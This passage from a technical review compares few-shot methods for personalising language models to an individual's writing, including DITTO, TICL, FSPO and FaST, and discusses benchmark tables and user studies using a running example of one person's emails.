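| All drafts written at the start | 57.3 |
| Reference model updated every round | 45.8 |

Writing new drafts adds almost 13 points. The model soon stops making the mistakes in its early drafts, so it learns less and less from them. Comparing drafts with each other adds only 2 points and relies on the doubtful assumption that the drafts improve steadily.

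Updating the reference model hurts performance most. In the worked example, the pair's effect on the weights had fallen to 0.18 when the margin reached 1.5. Replacing the reference with the current model resets the margin to 0 and the effect to 0.5, so the same few emails again have a large effect on the weights. Shaikh and colleagues suspect that this leads to overfitting.

SPIN, an earlier method from *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024), does update the reference every round. It also trains a model to prefer human-written responses to its own, but starts with 50,000 prompts. Over several rounds, it raised a 7-billion-weight model's average on six general benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16. Chen and colleagues prove that SPIN's training settles only when the model's responses have the same distribution as the human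 ones, which they note caps its performance. That goal is sensible with 50,000 varied responses, but a model that exactly matched seven emails would just reproduce them. On DITTO's emails and blog posts, SPIN won 51.6% of comparisons, fewer than plain fine-tuning (56.8%).

Generating ten drafts per example instead of two raised DITTO's win rate by about 21% and made its results more consistent across authors, but more than ten added little. Running more than six rounds eventually made the results worse, probably because of overfitting. Replacing DPO with a similar algorithm made little difference.

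As with prompting, the starting model needs to follow instructions already. When Shaikh and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained version of Mistral 7B on the examples, its texts won only 10.4% of comparisons with DITTO's. They didn't report running DITTO from that version, but DITTO's first stage is fine-tuning, so it would have had a poor start.

### Later tests of the idea

Jin, Zhu and colleagues tested a simpler form of the central comparison in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026). They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on users' texts, then applied DPO with each user's text as the winner and one draft from the base model as the loser. The table shows word overlap with what the users wrote (ROUGE-1). The last row is their method, GAP-DPO.

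| Training | Abstracts | Product reviews | Headlines | Book reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 0.367 | 0.441 | 0.224 | 0.308 |
| Then DPO, user's text over a draft | 0.249 | 0.327 | 0.164 | 0.332 |
| Then GAP-DPO | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.264 | 0.386 |

Training the model to prefer the user's text to a draft made the results worse on three of the four tasks. This is a reason for caution about the basic idea, but it doesn't test DITTO directly. The comparison used one draft per text instead of ten, a learning rate 50 times as high and a coefficient of 1.0 instead of 0.05. It also seems to have trained one model for all 50 users. Its drafts came from the base model, which resembles the version of DITTO that wrote all its drafts at the start. That version also did badly.

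GAP-DPO uses the model's own drafts as both winner and loser. It generates ten drafts, scores each by its word overlap with the user's text, and looks for a pair whose scores differ widely and which the model doesn't already rank correctly. The user's text determines which draft wins, but the model never has to imitate it directly. The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because training and evaluation use the same kind of score.

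Jin and colleagues also found no clear benefit from generating new drafts after each pass, whereas new drafts were important in DITTO. Both results may be right, because two drafts from the same model can stay closely matched for some time, while an old draft soon becomes easy to tell from the person's text.

Bu, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference*, choose the losing draft more deliberately. Their method, CoPE, fine-tunes an adapter for one user, generates three drafts, and trains against the one whose probability is lowest under the adapted model relative to the general model. It uses the same comparison to write new texts. Suppose the general model gives "Dear" a probability of 0.6 and "We" 0.05, while Maya's adapter changes these to 0.3 and 0.25. Ordinary generation would still favour "Dear". In its simplest form, CoPE divides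 the adapted probability by the general one, which gives 0.5 for "Dear" and 5 for "We", so it writes "We". It excludes words below a minimum probability.

For 100 users with long histories, CoPE improved word overlap by an average of 5.67% over fine-tuning alone. When Jin and colleagues used only CoPE's method of choosing drafts, without training for each user, it did worse than fine-tuning on three of their four tasks. Much of CoPE's gain may therefore come from the extra contrast during writing.

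*FaST* (2025) trains a reward model to predict what the person would choose, scores the drafts with it, and uses the scores to form the pairs for DPO. This avoids assuming that every draft is worse than the person's text. It could keep good drafts from being rejected automatically, but only if the reward model is accurate, which is hard to achieve with little data.

In *HyPerAlign*, Gârbacea and Tan (2025) compared DITTO with prompts containing written descriptions. They had a model infer up to ten hypotheses about each author's style and personality, then put these in the prompt. With GPT-4 as the writer, its texts beat DITTO's in 97% of comparisons for emails and blog posts and 55% for news. However, the judge used the same hypotheses as its criteria, so a text could win by following an inaccurate description. The comparison is fairer with Mistral 7B as the writer, because DITTO uses the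 same model. The win rate was then 67% for both kinds of writing, though a 70-billion-parameter model had inferred the hypotheses and the judge still used them as its criteria.

### The same loop in a prompt

TICL, from *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), adapts DITTO's loop for models whose weights users can't change. It puts the rejected drafts in the prompt, along with explanations of what is wrong with them.

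1. Set one example aside, put others in the prompt, and have the model write a draft for the missing example's task.
2. Give the model the draft and the person's text. Ask it to explain briefly how their styles differ and what to change, and to decide whether the draft already matches the person's style.
3. If it doesn't match, add the draft and the explanation to the example, with a label marking the draft as inconsistent. If it does, discard the draft.
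4. Repeat with the next example, using the expanded prompt. After four passes, keep the version of the prompt that did best on held-out texts.

For Maya's email to Tom, an explanation might read "Delete the greeting and the apology, start with the late report, and end with 'Cheers'." TICL keeps each correction beside the draft that prompted it, whereas PROSE would merge them into one description. With seven examples and four passes, TICL produces at most 28 rejected drafts, a tenth of DITTO's 280. Cho and colleagues generate the drafts one at a time because drafts written together tended to repeat the same mistakes.

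The researchers tested TICL with two models from 2024 on the same collections of writing that DITTO used. GPT-4o was the judge and saw five of each author's texts. The researchers chose the ten authors in each collection whose writing GPT-4o recognised most reliably, so people with less consistent styles are under-represented. The table shows TICL's win rates in percent, first against DITTO's texts and then against the author's own text for the task.

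| Model and method | DITTO, emails and essays | DITTO, news | Author, emails and essays | Author, news |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, examples | 42.5 | 76.5 | 21.0 | 25.5 |
| GPT-4o, examples and style analysis | 41.0 | 74.5 | 12.0 | 21.5 |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 53.0 | 82.5 | 31.0 | 28.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, examples | 74.0 | 86.5 | 43.5 | 53.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, examples and style analysis | 71.5 | 90.0 | 44.0 | 51.0 |
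| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 79.5 | 91.5 | 54.5 | 57.0 |

DITTO's texts won 25% of comparisons with the authors' emails and essays and 10% with their news articles. Another baseline, OPRO, repeatedly rewrites a general instruction to improve its score. It never won more than 23.5% of comparisons with DITTO, apparently because general advice such as using simple sentences helped less than seeing the author's texts.

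TICL won an average of 76.6% of comparisons with DITTO, but just putting the examples in the prompt won 69.9%. Most of the advantage therefore comes from the difference in models, since DITTO ran on the much smaller Mistral 7B. Testing both methods on the same model would be more informative, but TICL worked poorly on Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini, which kept imitating the drafts labelled as bad. Shaikh and colleagues tried DITTO on only one size of model.

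The judge chose the text that was more consistent with five earlier ones, and people's writing varies, so Claude 3 Sonnet's wins over the authors don't show that it wrote better than they did. Cho and colleagues also suspect that the news articles were in Claude's training data.

Removing parts of TICL changed the win rate against the authors' emails and essays as follows.

| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Sonnet |
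| --- | --- | --- |
| Full TICL | 31.0 | 54.5 |
| First drafts written without examples | 28.5 | 52.0 |
| Rejected drafts without explanations | 23.5 | 46.0 |
| Final prompt instead of the best one | 22.5 | 54.0 |
| No rejected drafts or explanations | 21.0 | 43.5 |

Rejected drafts alone add 2.5 points for either model, while explanations add another 7.5 to 8.5. With GPT-4o, choosing the best version of the prompt matters just as much. Without that choice, TICL is barely better than giving examples alone, so a user with no texts to spare for validation might gain very little. A language model also judges which version is best, so the choice may favour prompts that suit the final judge.

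A finished prompt doesn't transfer well between models. GPT-4o's win rate was only 18.3% with the prompt developed for Claude 3 Sonnet, lower than with plain examples, and Claude with GPT-4o's prompt also did slightly worse than with plain examples. Swapping only the explanations made no significant difference. A model therefore seems to gain little from another model's mistakes, which fits DITTO's poor results with outdated drafts.

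*LC-ICL* (2026) uses a similar approach to extract information from text, placing a model's own labelled errors beside correct examples. Because that task has known answers, a second model can check each prediction against the correct answer before labelling the error. TICL has to rely on the model's judgement of what is wrong with a draft, since there is no single correct way to write an email. If the model wrongly comments "too long, keep it under 50 words", the prompt will repeat that limit every time Maya uses it.

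The longer prompt also costs more to process. Four passes over Maya's four emails could produce 16 rejected drafts. If each draft were 80 words long and came with a 30-word explanation, her prompt would grow from about 170 words of examples to more than 1,900. Some providers reduce the cost by storing the processed prompt between requests.

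## Using data from other people to learn faster about one

When Maya's emails fit two descriptions equally well, a model relies on its prior, which it can improve by learning from many people's examples. If 300 of 1,000 earlier users joked only with people they knew well and 10 joked only when letting someone down, the first description is 30 times as likely as the second to be true of Maya.

Data from earlier users also show which preferences tend to occur together. Suppose 60% of people who want no greeting also want long messages set out in bullet points, compared with 20% of everyone else. None of Maya's emails is long enough to show whether she wants bullet points. But given her emails, the probability that she wants no greeting is 0.92, so the probability that she wants bullet points in long messages is 0.92 × 0.6 + 0.08 × 0.2 ≈ 0.57, compared with 0.24 for a random person.

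In most research on this approach, people choose between responses instead of supplying their own writing. An email contains much more information than a choice, so the results may not apply to writing samples.

### Learning at two levels

Meta-learning trains a system on many small learning problems so that it gets better at solving new ones. In personalisation, each person is one problem, and training repeats four steps.

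1. Pick a person and divide their data into a support set and a query set.
2. Adapt to that person using only the support set.
3. Measure the error on the query set.
4. Change whatever people share, such as the starting weights, so that the same adaptation would have led to a smaller error.

A new person then supplies a support set, and the system carries out step 2. Meta-learning trains the model to suit each person once it has a few of their examples, whereas pooling everyone's data would train it to suit people on average.

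Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, apply this to choices. They score a text y for person i with rᵢ(x, y) = Σ wᵢₖφₖ(x, y), where everyone shares the scoring functions φₖ and only the weights wᵢₖ are personal. Adaptation starts from shared weights w₀ and takes a few small steps that make the person's choices more probable:

wᵢ = w₀ − η∇Lᵢ(w₀).

The outer level then adjusts w₀ and the scoring functions based on how well wᵢ predicts the person's other choices. The method learns only a few weights for each person, which limits overfitting.

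### FSPO: choices in the prompt

A model can adapt to a person without any change to its weights. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) put a person's choices in the prompt, followed by a new question. In training, the new question also has a preferred and a rejected response, and the model learns to favour the preferred one. Different people prefer different responses to the same question, so the model does best if it uses the choices in the prompt.

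The IPO loss is (h − 1/(2β))², where h is the difference between the two log-ratios in DPO's loss. It is lowest when h equals 1/(2β), whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as h increases. Eight choices between two responses can distinguish at most 2⁸, or 256, kinds of people.

In an extended version, the model first writes a description of the person from their choices, then answers using both the description and the choices. Training favours descriptions closer to the true one, which is known because the people in the training data are synthetic. In one example, the true description was of a travel blogger who loved spontaneous adventures and dark humour, and the model inferred a thoughtful, empathetic nature lover who valued human connection. Singh and colleagues consider this a good match, but the inferred description would fit many people.

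The table shows win rates, in percent, for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, after training on synthetic choices. GPT-4o compared its answers to new questions with the original model's. Users in the review task differed in how positive and concise they wanted reviews to be. The general questions came from 1,500 synthetic people of different ages, genders and regions.

| Method | Reviews, familiar users | Reviews, new combinations of traits | General questions |
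| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices in the prompt, no training | 69.1 | 59.1 | 63.2 |
| Training on everyone's choices pooled | – | – | 72.4 |
| FSPO | 80.4 | 73.6 | 82.6 |
| FSPO with an inferred description | 92.3 | 84.6 | 90.3 |
| True description in the prompt | – | – | 90.9 |

The pooled model won 72.4% of comparisons without any information about the individual, so about two-thirds of FSPO's improvement on general questions may come from better answers for everyone. FSPO's win rate rose with the number of choices, from 65.7% with one to 69.3% with two, 72.1% with four and 82.6% with eight. With four or fewer, it did no better than the pooled model.

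Singh and colleagues also tested FSPO with 50 real people, who each made nine choices and then compared answers to 11 other questions. Participants preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on the same dataset 72% of the time. The researchers kept length and formatting similar, but they didn't include the pooled model or the original model with the choices in its prompt, so the study can't show how much the personal choices helped.

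PRISM, a collection of real people's choices, provides better evidence on that. FSPO predicted which response a new person would prefer 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for pooled training. However, predicting a choice is easier than writing a text the person likes. The questions in the human study were also mostly about recommendations, such as hobbies, not about how to write.

### Making synthetic people useful

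Singh and colleagues credit the variety and consistency of the synthetic data for the transfer to real people. For variety, they had a model list several viewpoints on each question, then a mixture of models write a response from each viewpoint. The average similarity between responses to the same question was 0.71, where 1 means identical in meaning, compared with 0.94 or more when one model simply answered repeatedly.

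Consistency was harder, because a short description leaves most preferences open. You can't tell what career advice someone wants from knowing that they are 22 and enjoy local festivals. When a description was too vague to settle a choice, GPT-4o picked a response at random and added a line to the description that would explain the pick. This cut the average entropy of the choices, a measure of their unpredictability, from 0.64 to 0.13, which is roughly the change from a 66–34 split to a 97–3 split. The random picks also gave people traits that a model relying on stereotypes might not have invented.

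Singh and colleagues discarded choices that changed when the responses appeared in the opposite order. They also regenerated data when people disagreed too much, since a model can't apply what it learns about one person to another if they have nothing in common. Both steps are sensible, but the researchers didn't report a human test of a model trained without them, so it's still unclear how much they matter for real users.

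### Neural processes

*Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) also learns from a person's choices, but summarises them as a list of numbers. One network converts each choice into such a list, the method averages the lists, and another network uses the average to predict the person's next choice. Averaging lets this method, a type of model called a neural process, handle any number of choices in any order. A second version uses the average to adjust a language model's internal calculations so that the model writes to suit that person.

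In a simulation with two kinds of people, the predictions were right 75% of the time with no choices from the person, 88% with three and 97% with ten. With no choices, the predictions could only reflect the population as a whole. The researchers then simulated people who preferred either the more helpful or the more honest of two AI responses, and tested only pairs where the more helpful response was the less honest one. A model trained on both groups together was right half the time. With ten choices, the neural process came close to models trained separately for each group. Real people differ in many more ways, so the method would probably need more choices from each person.

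How useful a choice is depends on how likely the two groups are to disagree about it. Kobalczyk and colleagues show that, after one choice, the best possible guess is wrong with probability

1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π),

where ρ is the correlation between helpfulness and honesty. The error is 25% if the two are unrelated, 37% if ρ is 0.7 and 50% if they always go together. Data from other people can therefore also help a system decide what to ask, by showing which pairs divide opinion.

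### Weights on readable features

*FaST* also uses choices, which people make in a fixed questionnaire. GPT-4o reads the questions and possible responses and names 20 features on which the responses differ, such as humour. A small model scores every response on each feature from 1 to 5. If φ(r) is the list of scores for response r and λ is the person's list of weights, the probability that they choose r is

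exp(λ·φ(r)) / Σₖ exp(λ·φ(rₖ)),

where the sum covers all the responses on offer. FaST looks for the weights that make the person's actual choices most probable. Everyone shares the features, but the method doesn't need anyone else's choices.

Suppose Maya compares drafts of emails to Tom on only two features, shortness and humour, with weights s and h. For simplicity, she always chooses the draft with the higher weighted total.

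| Chosen draft (shortness, humour) | Rejected draft | What the choice implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5, 1 | 2, 4 | h is less than s |
| 2, 4 | 3, 1 | h is more than 0.33s |
| 4, 1 | 2, 4 | h is less than 0.67s |
| 3, 4 | 4, 2 | h is more than 0.5s |

The first two choices together show that both weights are positive. After four choices, the weight on humour must be between 50% and 67% of the weight on shortness. The choices narrow the range quickly because each one makes Maya give up some of one quality to get more of the other.

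If the system also had a weight for greetings and none of these drafts contained a greeting, a starting value learned from other people would help. The more features there are, the harder it is to set every weight from a few examples. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses 13 features and notes that many combinations of them can explain a few choices.

A weighted sum also can't capture everything Maya wants. A positive weight on shortness gives a 10-word email a higher score than a 70-word one, although she only wants emails to stay under 80 words. To represent her rule about jokes, the system would need a feature such as "the humour suits the recipient".

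FaST's tests used simulated users with up to 64 answers each. FaST correctly predicted 69% of new choices among three actions in a fantasy game and 75% among four explanations, compared with 64% and 72% for a conventional reward model. For the explanations, FaST remained accurate with only 16 answers. Learning the weights of eight users took about seven seconds without a specialised chip.

### Borrowing examples from similar people

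A system can also find earlier users who resemble the new one and put their examples in the prompt. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated users. Each new user had made five choices on random questions. The system found the 20 most similar of 10,000 past users and added to the prompt three of their preferred responses to questions like the one the new user was asking.

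With the best of three similarity measures, borrowing responses from other users worked slightly better than using the new user's own choices. The borrowed responses were also more relevant to the question, so the small gain may not come from similar taste.

### Training a model to write profiles

Work on trained profiles uses people's texts or records of past activity instead of their choices. In *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization*, Ju, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to describe a person from their 15 most recent items, such as headlines or tweets. The reward for this model depends on two tests that use another model.

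- Given the profile, the judge ranks one further text by the person among eight by other people.
- Given that text, the judge ranks the person's profile among eight profiles of other people.

Each test gives a reward of 1/log₂(r + 1), where r is the rank of the correct item, so first place earns 1 and third place earns 0.5. The second test discourages descriptions that fit everyone, so it would give the model little reason to mention that Maya names a day. But it could also lead the model to leave out common habits that a writing model's default style lacks, such as using contractions.

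To test the profiles, the researchers trained another model to write from them. The table shows the word overlap (ROUGE-1) between that model's text and what each person wrote, for the better of two versions of the method.

| Information about the person | Headlines | Paper titles | Tweets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.160 | 0.441 | 0.511 |
| Profile from the same small model, untrained | 0.183 | 0.463 | 0.520 |
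| Profile from Gemini 3 Pro | 0.195 | 0.486 | 0.526 |
| Profile from the trained model | 0.199 | 0.494 | 0.536 |
| The 15 texts themselves | 0.210 | 0.498 | 0.542 |

After training, the small model's profiles were more useful than Gemini 3 Pro's. The original texts still did best on all three tasks, and Ju and colleagues attribute their lead to the measure.

The profiles may also describe subjects more than style. In one of the paper's examples, the judge can match a profile of a language-processing researcher to the right article just by ruling out chemistry and biology. The better version of the method compares people with similar interests, which makes it harder to match by subject but still doesn't require the profile to mention style.

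*Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) describes how one user's profile changed during similar training. Early versions included speculation about the user's lifestyle, while later ones were limited to patterns in the record, such as visits to parks and casual restaurants.

*PrefReward* builds a preference matrix from ten of a person's texts without training. It uses the same 41 style labels for everyone, including "formal", "concise" and "vivid". At each position in a text, the method records the probability that the language model assigns to each label as the next word, then averages these probabilities across the text to get one row of the matrix. It generates ten drafts of the new text and keeps the one whose label probabilities are closest to the person's average.

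With Llama 2 7B, this raised ROUGE-1 only from 0.314 to 0.316. With a smaller model already trained on the task, the method scored 0.339, compared with 0.328 for putting past texts in the prompt. Lists of 5 or 10 labels worked worse than the full list of 41. The matrix is easy to read, but the probability that the next word is "formal" seems a very indirect measure of how formal a text is.

### The pull towards the average

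A prior learned from other people makes a system treat each new person as more typical than their examples suggest. Suppose people's average email lengths follow a bell curve with a mean of 120 words and a standard deviation of 30, and each person's emails vary around their own average with a standard deviation of 30. After four emails, the best estimate of a person's average gives a weight of 0.8 to the average of those emails and 0.2 to the population mean. Maya's four emails average 42.5 words, so her estimate is 0.8 × 42.5 + 0.2 × 120 = 58 words.

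Across the population, this lowers the expected squared error from 225 to 180. But for someone whose true average is m words from the mean, the expected squared error is 144 + 0.04m². This exceeds 225 when m is over 45, so the prior makes the estimate worse for about 13% of people, probably including Maya. The prior matters less with more data, and after 20 emails her own writing would have a weight of 0.95.

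Links between preferences can mislead a system in the same way. If few people who skip greetings make jokes, and Maya skips greetings, the system will need more evidence to infer that she likes to make jokes.

Cai and colleagues try to protect people with unusual preferences by giving more weight in training to those whose preferences remain hard to predict after the model has adapted to them. Some of these people may be hard to predict only because their choices are inconsistent, in which case the extra weight would be wasted.

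*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), which also uses choices, keeps some prior probability for people unlike anyone seen before. It also relies on the population model only while it predicts past users' choices better than learning about each person separately. This comparison guards against a poor population model, but it wouldn't detect that a particular new user is unusual.

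Some results suggest that the pull can be small. *P-GenRM* (2026) sorted the people in PRISM into groups with between 18 and 930 examples each. Its accuracy at predicting choices was 65.2% when every group counted equally and 65.3% when every example did, so small groups weren't generally at a disadvantage. Accuracy still varied from 58% to 75% between groups, and the test doesn't show what happens to someone who fits none of them. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) recommends reporting accuracy for each user as well as the average, which would reveal such cases.

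FaST fits each person's weights separately, which avoids a population average. One of its simulated users was Grog, an aggressive barbarian whom GPT-4o's cautious options suited poorly. The options Grog chose scored 2.87 out of 5 for how well they suited the character, while the actions FaST generated scored 3.30. FaST's average across characters was 3.55. The features let FaST go further in Grog's preferred direction than any of the available options.

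### Synthetic people and access to real data

Synthetic people are useful for training because they behave consistently, but that consistency also makes them less realistic. Harry and Feng (2026) prove in *Personas Are Not People* that, under two assumptions, simulations with fixed personas can't fully reproduce how a population's behaviour depends on its circumstances. More detailed personas don't solve the problem. A model trained on people who either always joke or never do may fail to infer that Maya jokes with Tom but not with a supplier.

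Synthetic people may also be too similar to one another. Zollo and colleagues had a model choose among eight responses on behalf of 1,000 personas. For almost 90% of the prompts, it chose the same response for most of the personas. This happened for only about half of the prompts with the researchers' own simulated users, which were random mixtures of ten reward models, although the researchers don't claim that these users behave like people. Too little variety in the training population pulls a person's estimate more strongly towards the average. If the population's email lengths had a standard deviation of 15 words instead of 30, the estimate for Maya would rise from 58 words to 81.

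Real data would help with both problems, but it is hard to get. Singh and colleagues generated nearly 1.4 million choices because they found no suitable public collection. A company with many users could train on their private emails and edits if it solved the consent problems. FaST needs less of this data, since its features come from the questionnaire and each person's answers can stay on their own device.

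Maya can't do the shared training herself, so she would need a model that someone else has trained and released. Most methods also require choices between texts, and she has only four emails. She could pair each email with a model's draft, as DITTO does, and mark her email as the preferred text. However, FSPO was trained on pairs of model-written responses, so it might not work correctly with hers, and in its synthetic tests four choices gave no advantage over pooled training.

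## Comparing the methods when examples are few

Maya could put her four emails in a prompt, turn them into a description, or use them to train a model. To test DITTO, Shaikh and colleagues ran the main direct comparison of prompting and training on so few texts.

### Twenty authors, seven texts each

Ten of the authors were students whose emails and blog posts about controversial topics came from the CMCC collection. The other ten wrote news articles, which came from the CCAT collection. Each method learned from seven texts by one author and then wrote new ones, which GPT-4 judged.

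The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won against the other six, so each column averages 50.

| Model and method | Emails and blog posts (CMCC) | News (CCAT) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, no examples (zero-shot) | 31.9 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4, examples in the prompt (few-shot) | 63.9 | 53.7 |
| Mistral 7B, no examples | 27.3 | 18.1 |
| Mistral 7B, examples in the prompt | 46.9 | 40.4 |
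| Mistral 7B, SPIN | 51.6 | 62.1 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuning | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| Mistral 7B, DITTO | 71.7 | 82.5 |

DITTO had the best average in both collections. Its lead over GPT-4 with examples was 29 points for news and 8 for emails and blog posts. All its leads were statistically significant except the 8-point one. Among the ten students, DITTO was best or joint best for five, and GPT-4 with examples was best for three.

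Fine-tuning's win rate averaged 56.8% for the students but varied widely between them. It was 18% for one student, 28% for another and 86% for a third, while DITTO's ranged only from 58% to 82%. One likely reason is that the settings were tuned on a single author from each collection, which could leave the model undertrained for another author or make it memorise that author's texts.

Mistral 7B is the only model in the table that the researchers both prompted and trained, so it gives the cleanest comparison. For news, fine-tuning beat prompting for all ten authors. For emails and blog posts, fine-tuning was ahead by 10 points on average, but the gap varied so much between students that its standard error is about 11 points. The two students for whom fine-tuning did worst were also the two for whom prompting Mistral did best, at 61% and 76%. This is partly because one method's losses count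 as wins for the others, but that would add only about 6 points to each of them. So if one method fails for someone like Maya, that is a good reason to try the other.

### Sixteen people and their own emails

Shaikh and colleagues' user study is closer to Maya's situation. The 16 participants supplied two emails for each of two tasks, then judged emails for two new tasks. They compared every pair of methods, for a total of 320 comparisons, and each method appeared in 128 of them.

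| Method | Model | Wins out of 128 | Win rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DITTO | Mistral 7B | 88 | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuning | Mistral 7B | 71 | 55.5 |
| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4 | 66 | 51.6 |
| Participant's own instructions | GPT-4 | 60 | 46.9 |
| No examples or instructions | GPT-4 | 35 | 27.3 |

DITTO was significantly better than every other method. Fine-tuning and prompting with examples were five wins apart, too close to rank.

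Both trained methods used Mistral 7B and all the prompted ones used GPT-4, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the model in the study. GPT-4 was much more capable, but its default style may have lowered its scores. Even with the examples in its prompt, it used words such as "appreciate", "greatly" and "trust" more than DITTO did. On the benchmark, GPT-4 with examples did 13 to 17 points better than Mistral with examples, which suggests that the stronger model helped overall. DITTO's advantage would probably have been larger if the study had prompted Mistral instead.

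The comparison also changes with slightly newer models. In Cho and colleagues' tests, Claude 3 Sonnet, given only the examples in its prompt, usually beat DITTO on emails and essays, but GPT-4o did not. A language model judged these tests, so they don't show what the writers themselves would have chosen.

The *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) also uses the student collection, with 27 tasks by 19 authors. In its method, a second model criticises each draft. The method scored slightly higher than an existing baseline on word overlap (0.265 against 0.257) and with three model judges. The test didn't include DITTO, so it doesn't show which approach is better.

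### Training with the examples still in the prompt

Prompting and fine-tuning can also work together. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on prompts that contained examples. For Maya, one training item might contain her emails to Ana and the supplier, then the task of writing to Tom and the email she wrote him. Whenever she wanted a new email, the prompt would again include her earlier ones.

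The researchers compared this combination with prompting alone and fine-tuning alone on 23 sets of reasoning problems, using three sizes of Gemma 2. None of the problems involved personal writing. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Examples | Method | 2B model | 9B model | 27B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | Prompting | 37.2 | 57.1 | 64.6 |
| 30 | Fine-tuning | 27.3 | 52.8 | 62.6 |
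| 30 | Both | 55.3 | 68.7 | 72.3 |
| About 150 | Prompting | 37.6 | 56.6 | 64.2 |
| About 150 | Fine-tuning | 50.7 | 69.7 | 72.6 |
| About 150 | Both | 67.5 | 78.7 | 81.8 |

Prompting barely improved with the extra examples, while fine-tuning improved enough to overtake it. Training often became worthwhile somewhere between 10 and 100 examples, depending on the task. With very few examples, combining the two typically did about as well as prompting alone, so Maya has little reason, based on these results, to expect a benefit from training on four emails.

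Which of the two simpler methods scored higher also depended on how the researchers trained the model. The table's results come from changing all the weights. When they trained an adapter for the 9B model instead, the score for fine-tuning on 30 examples rose from 52.8% to 59.1%, slightly above prompting. The prompts contained no instructions, so prompting might have done better in ordinary use.

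The study's translation tests are somewhat closer to writing. The combination was slightly better than prompting at translating English into Kurdish, but both kinds of training slightly reduced quality when translating from less common languages into English. Bornschein and colleagues suspect that the models were already well trained to write English translations and lost some of that skill. The same could happen with emails, which models also write fluently before any personal training.

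Anyone who uses the combination with a large archive also has to choose which examples go in each training prompt. *Contrast Matters* (2026) reports that a model trained with random examples gains little from a closely related example, while a model trained with only similar ones is less accurate on tasks with no close match. Mixing the two worked better on translation and on turning questions into database queries. Maya can avoid the problem by including all her other emails in each prompt.

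Bornschein and colleagues also offer a way to choose training settings without setting any texts aside. It scores the model on each text before training on it, using the identity

log p(y₁, …, yₙ) = log p(y₁) + log p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁).

With ten emails, the model would predict the second after training on the first, the third after training on the first two, and so on. Maya would repeat this for each combination of settings and keep the one with the highest total score. Each combination would get ten scores, compared with three if she set three emails aside for validation. But these scores have the same weakness as held-out loss when used to judge the quality of the drafts.

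### Hundreds of examples per person

When more data is available, training can improve one aspect of an imitation and make another worse. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) used Qwen3-8B to answer interview questions as 100 public figures. It compared putting 100 past answers in the prompt with training an adapter for each person on about 1,375 answers. It also trained one shared adapter on answers from 1,000 people.

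| Method | Content match (1–5) | Contradictions (%) | Personality match (%) | Factual questions correct (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No examples | 2.67 | 14.7 | 74.8 | 74.4 |
| 100 examples in the prompt | 2.73 | 13.8 | 74.8 | 75.4 |
| Adapter for each person | 2.44 | 16.6 | 77.8 | 79.0 |
| One shared adapter | 2.33 | 18.2 | 61.4 | 76.3 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the personal adapters captured how people communicate but not what they know. The results only partly support this. The adapters' answers contradicted known facts about the person more often, but the adapters also did better on multiple-choice questions about such facts. They seem to have stored some facts that did not reliably appear in their open-ended answers.

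The evidence on style is also indirect. A language model rated each person as low, neutral or high on five personality traits, and the score measures how closely those ratings matched the person's real answers. One step on one trait is worth 10 points, so the adapters' 3-point gain is equivalent to a one-step improvement on one trait for about three people in ten. The source material was speech, and a personality rating is weak evidence of how someone writes greetings or sign-offs. Maya's tasks supply the facts she needs, so the contradictions matter less to her than to someone building a simulated interviewee.

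*Small Is Enough* (Chakravorty, 2026) tested personal writing directly, but with only one author. Adapters trained on 414 paragraphs from that person's scientific papers rewrote AI-edited text, with the aim of making it sound more like the author. The rewrites contained fewer signs of AI editing, but their measured style barely moved towards the author's. A classifier that distinguished the author's paragraphs from AI versions gave the rewrites an average probability of 0.51 to 0.53 of being the author's, where 0.5 would favour neither. Some of the papers had co-authors, so the training text may not have had a single clear style. The study didn't test prompting with examples.

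Fine-tuning did better than prompting in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, where the tasks were headlines, paper titles and tweets. This was true with both Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. With Llama, the average word overlap was 0.259 for fine-tuning and 0.198 for prompting. However, prompting used five excerpts per author, while fine-tuning used up to 50 texts. Fine-tuning on paper titles also improved with more total training, so less training would have made it look worse.

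### Personalised training with real users

The largest test with real people was on chat replies. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 people who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. The original dataset had an average of about 46 ratings per person. The returning participants talked to four models without knowing which was which, then ranked them.

Two of the four models compared were trained from Llama 3.1 8B. One learned from all users' pooled ratings, and the other also learned a short code for each user, equivalent to ten tokens at the start of the prompt. The third model received a written description of the user, with either demographics alone or demographics and a summary of the person's preferences. The fourth was the original model.

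| Model | Chosen as best first reply (%) | Rating compared with the original model (0–100 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised training | 31.8 | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5 | +4.3 |
| Original model | 22.0 | 0 |
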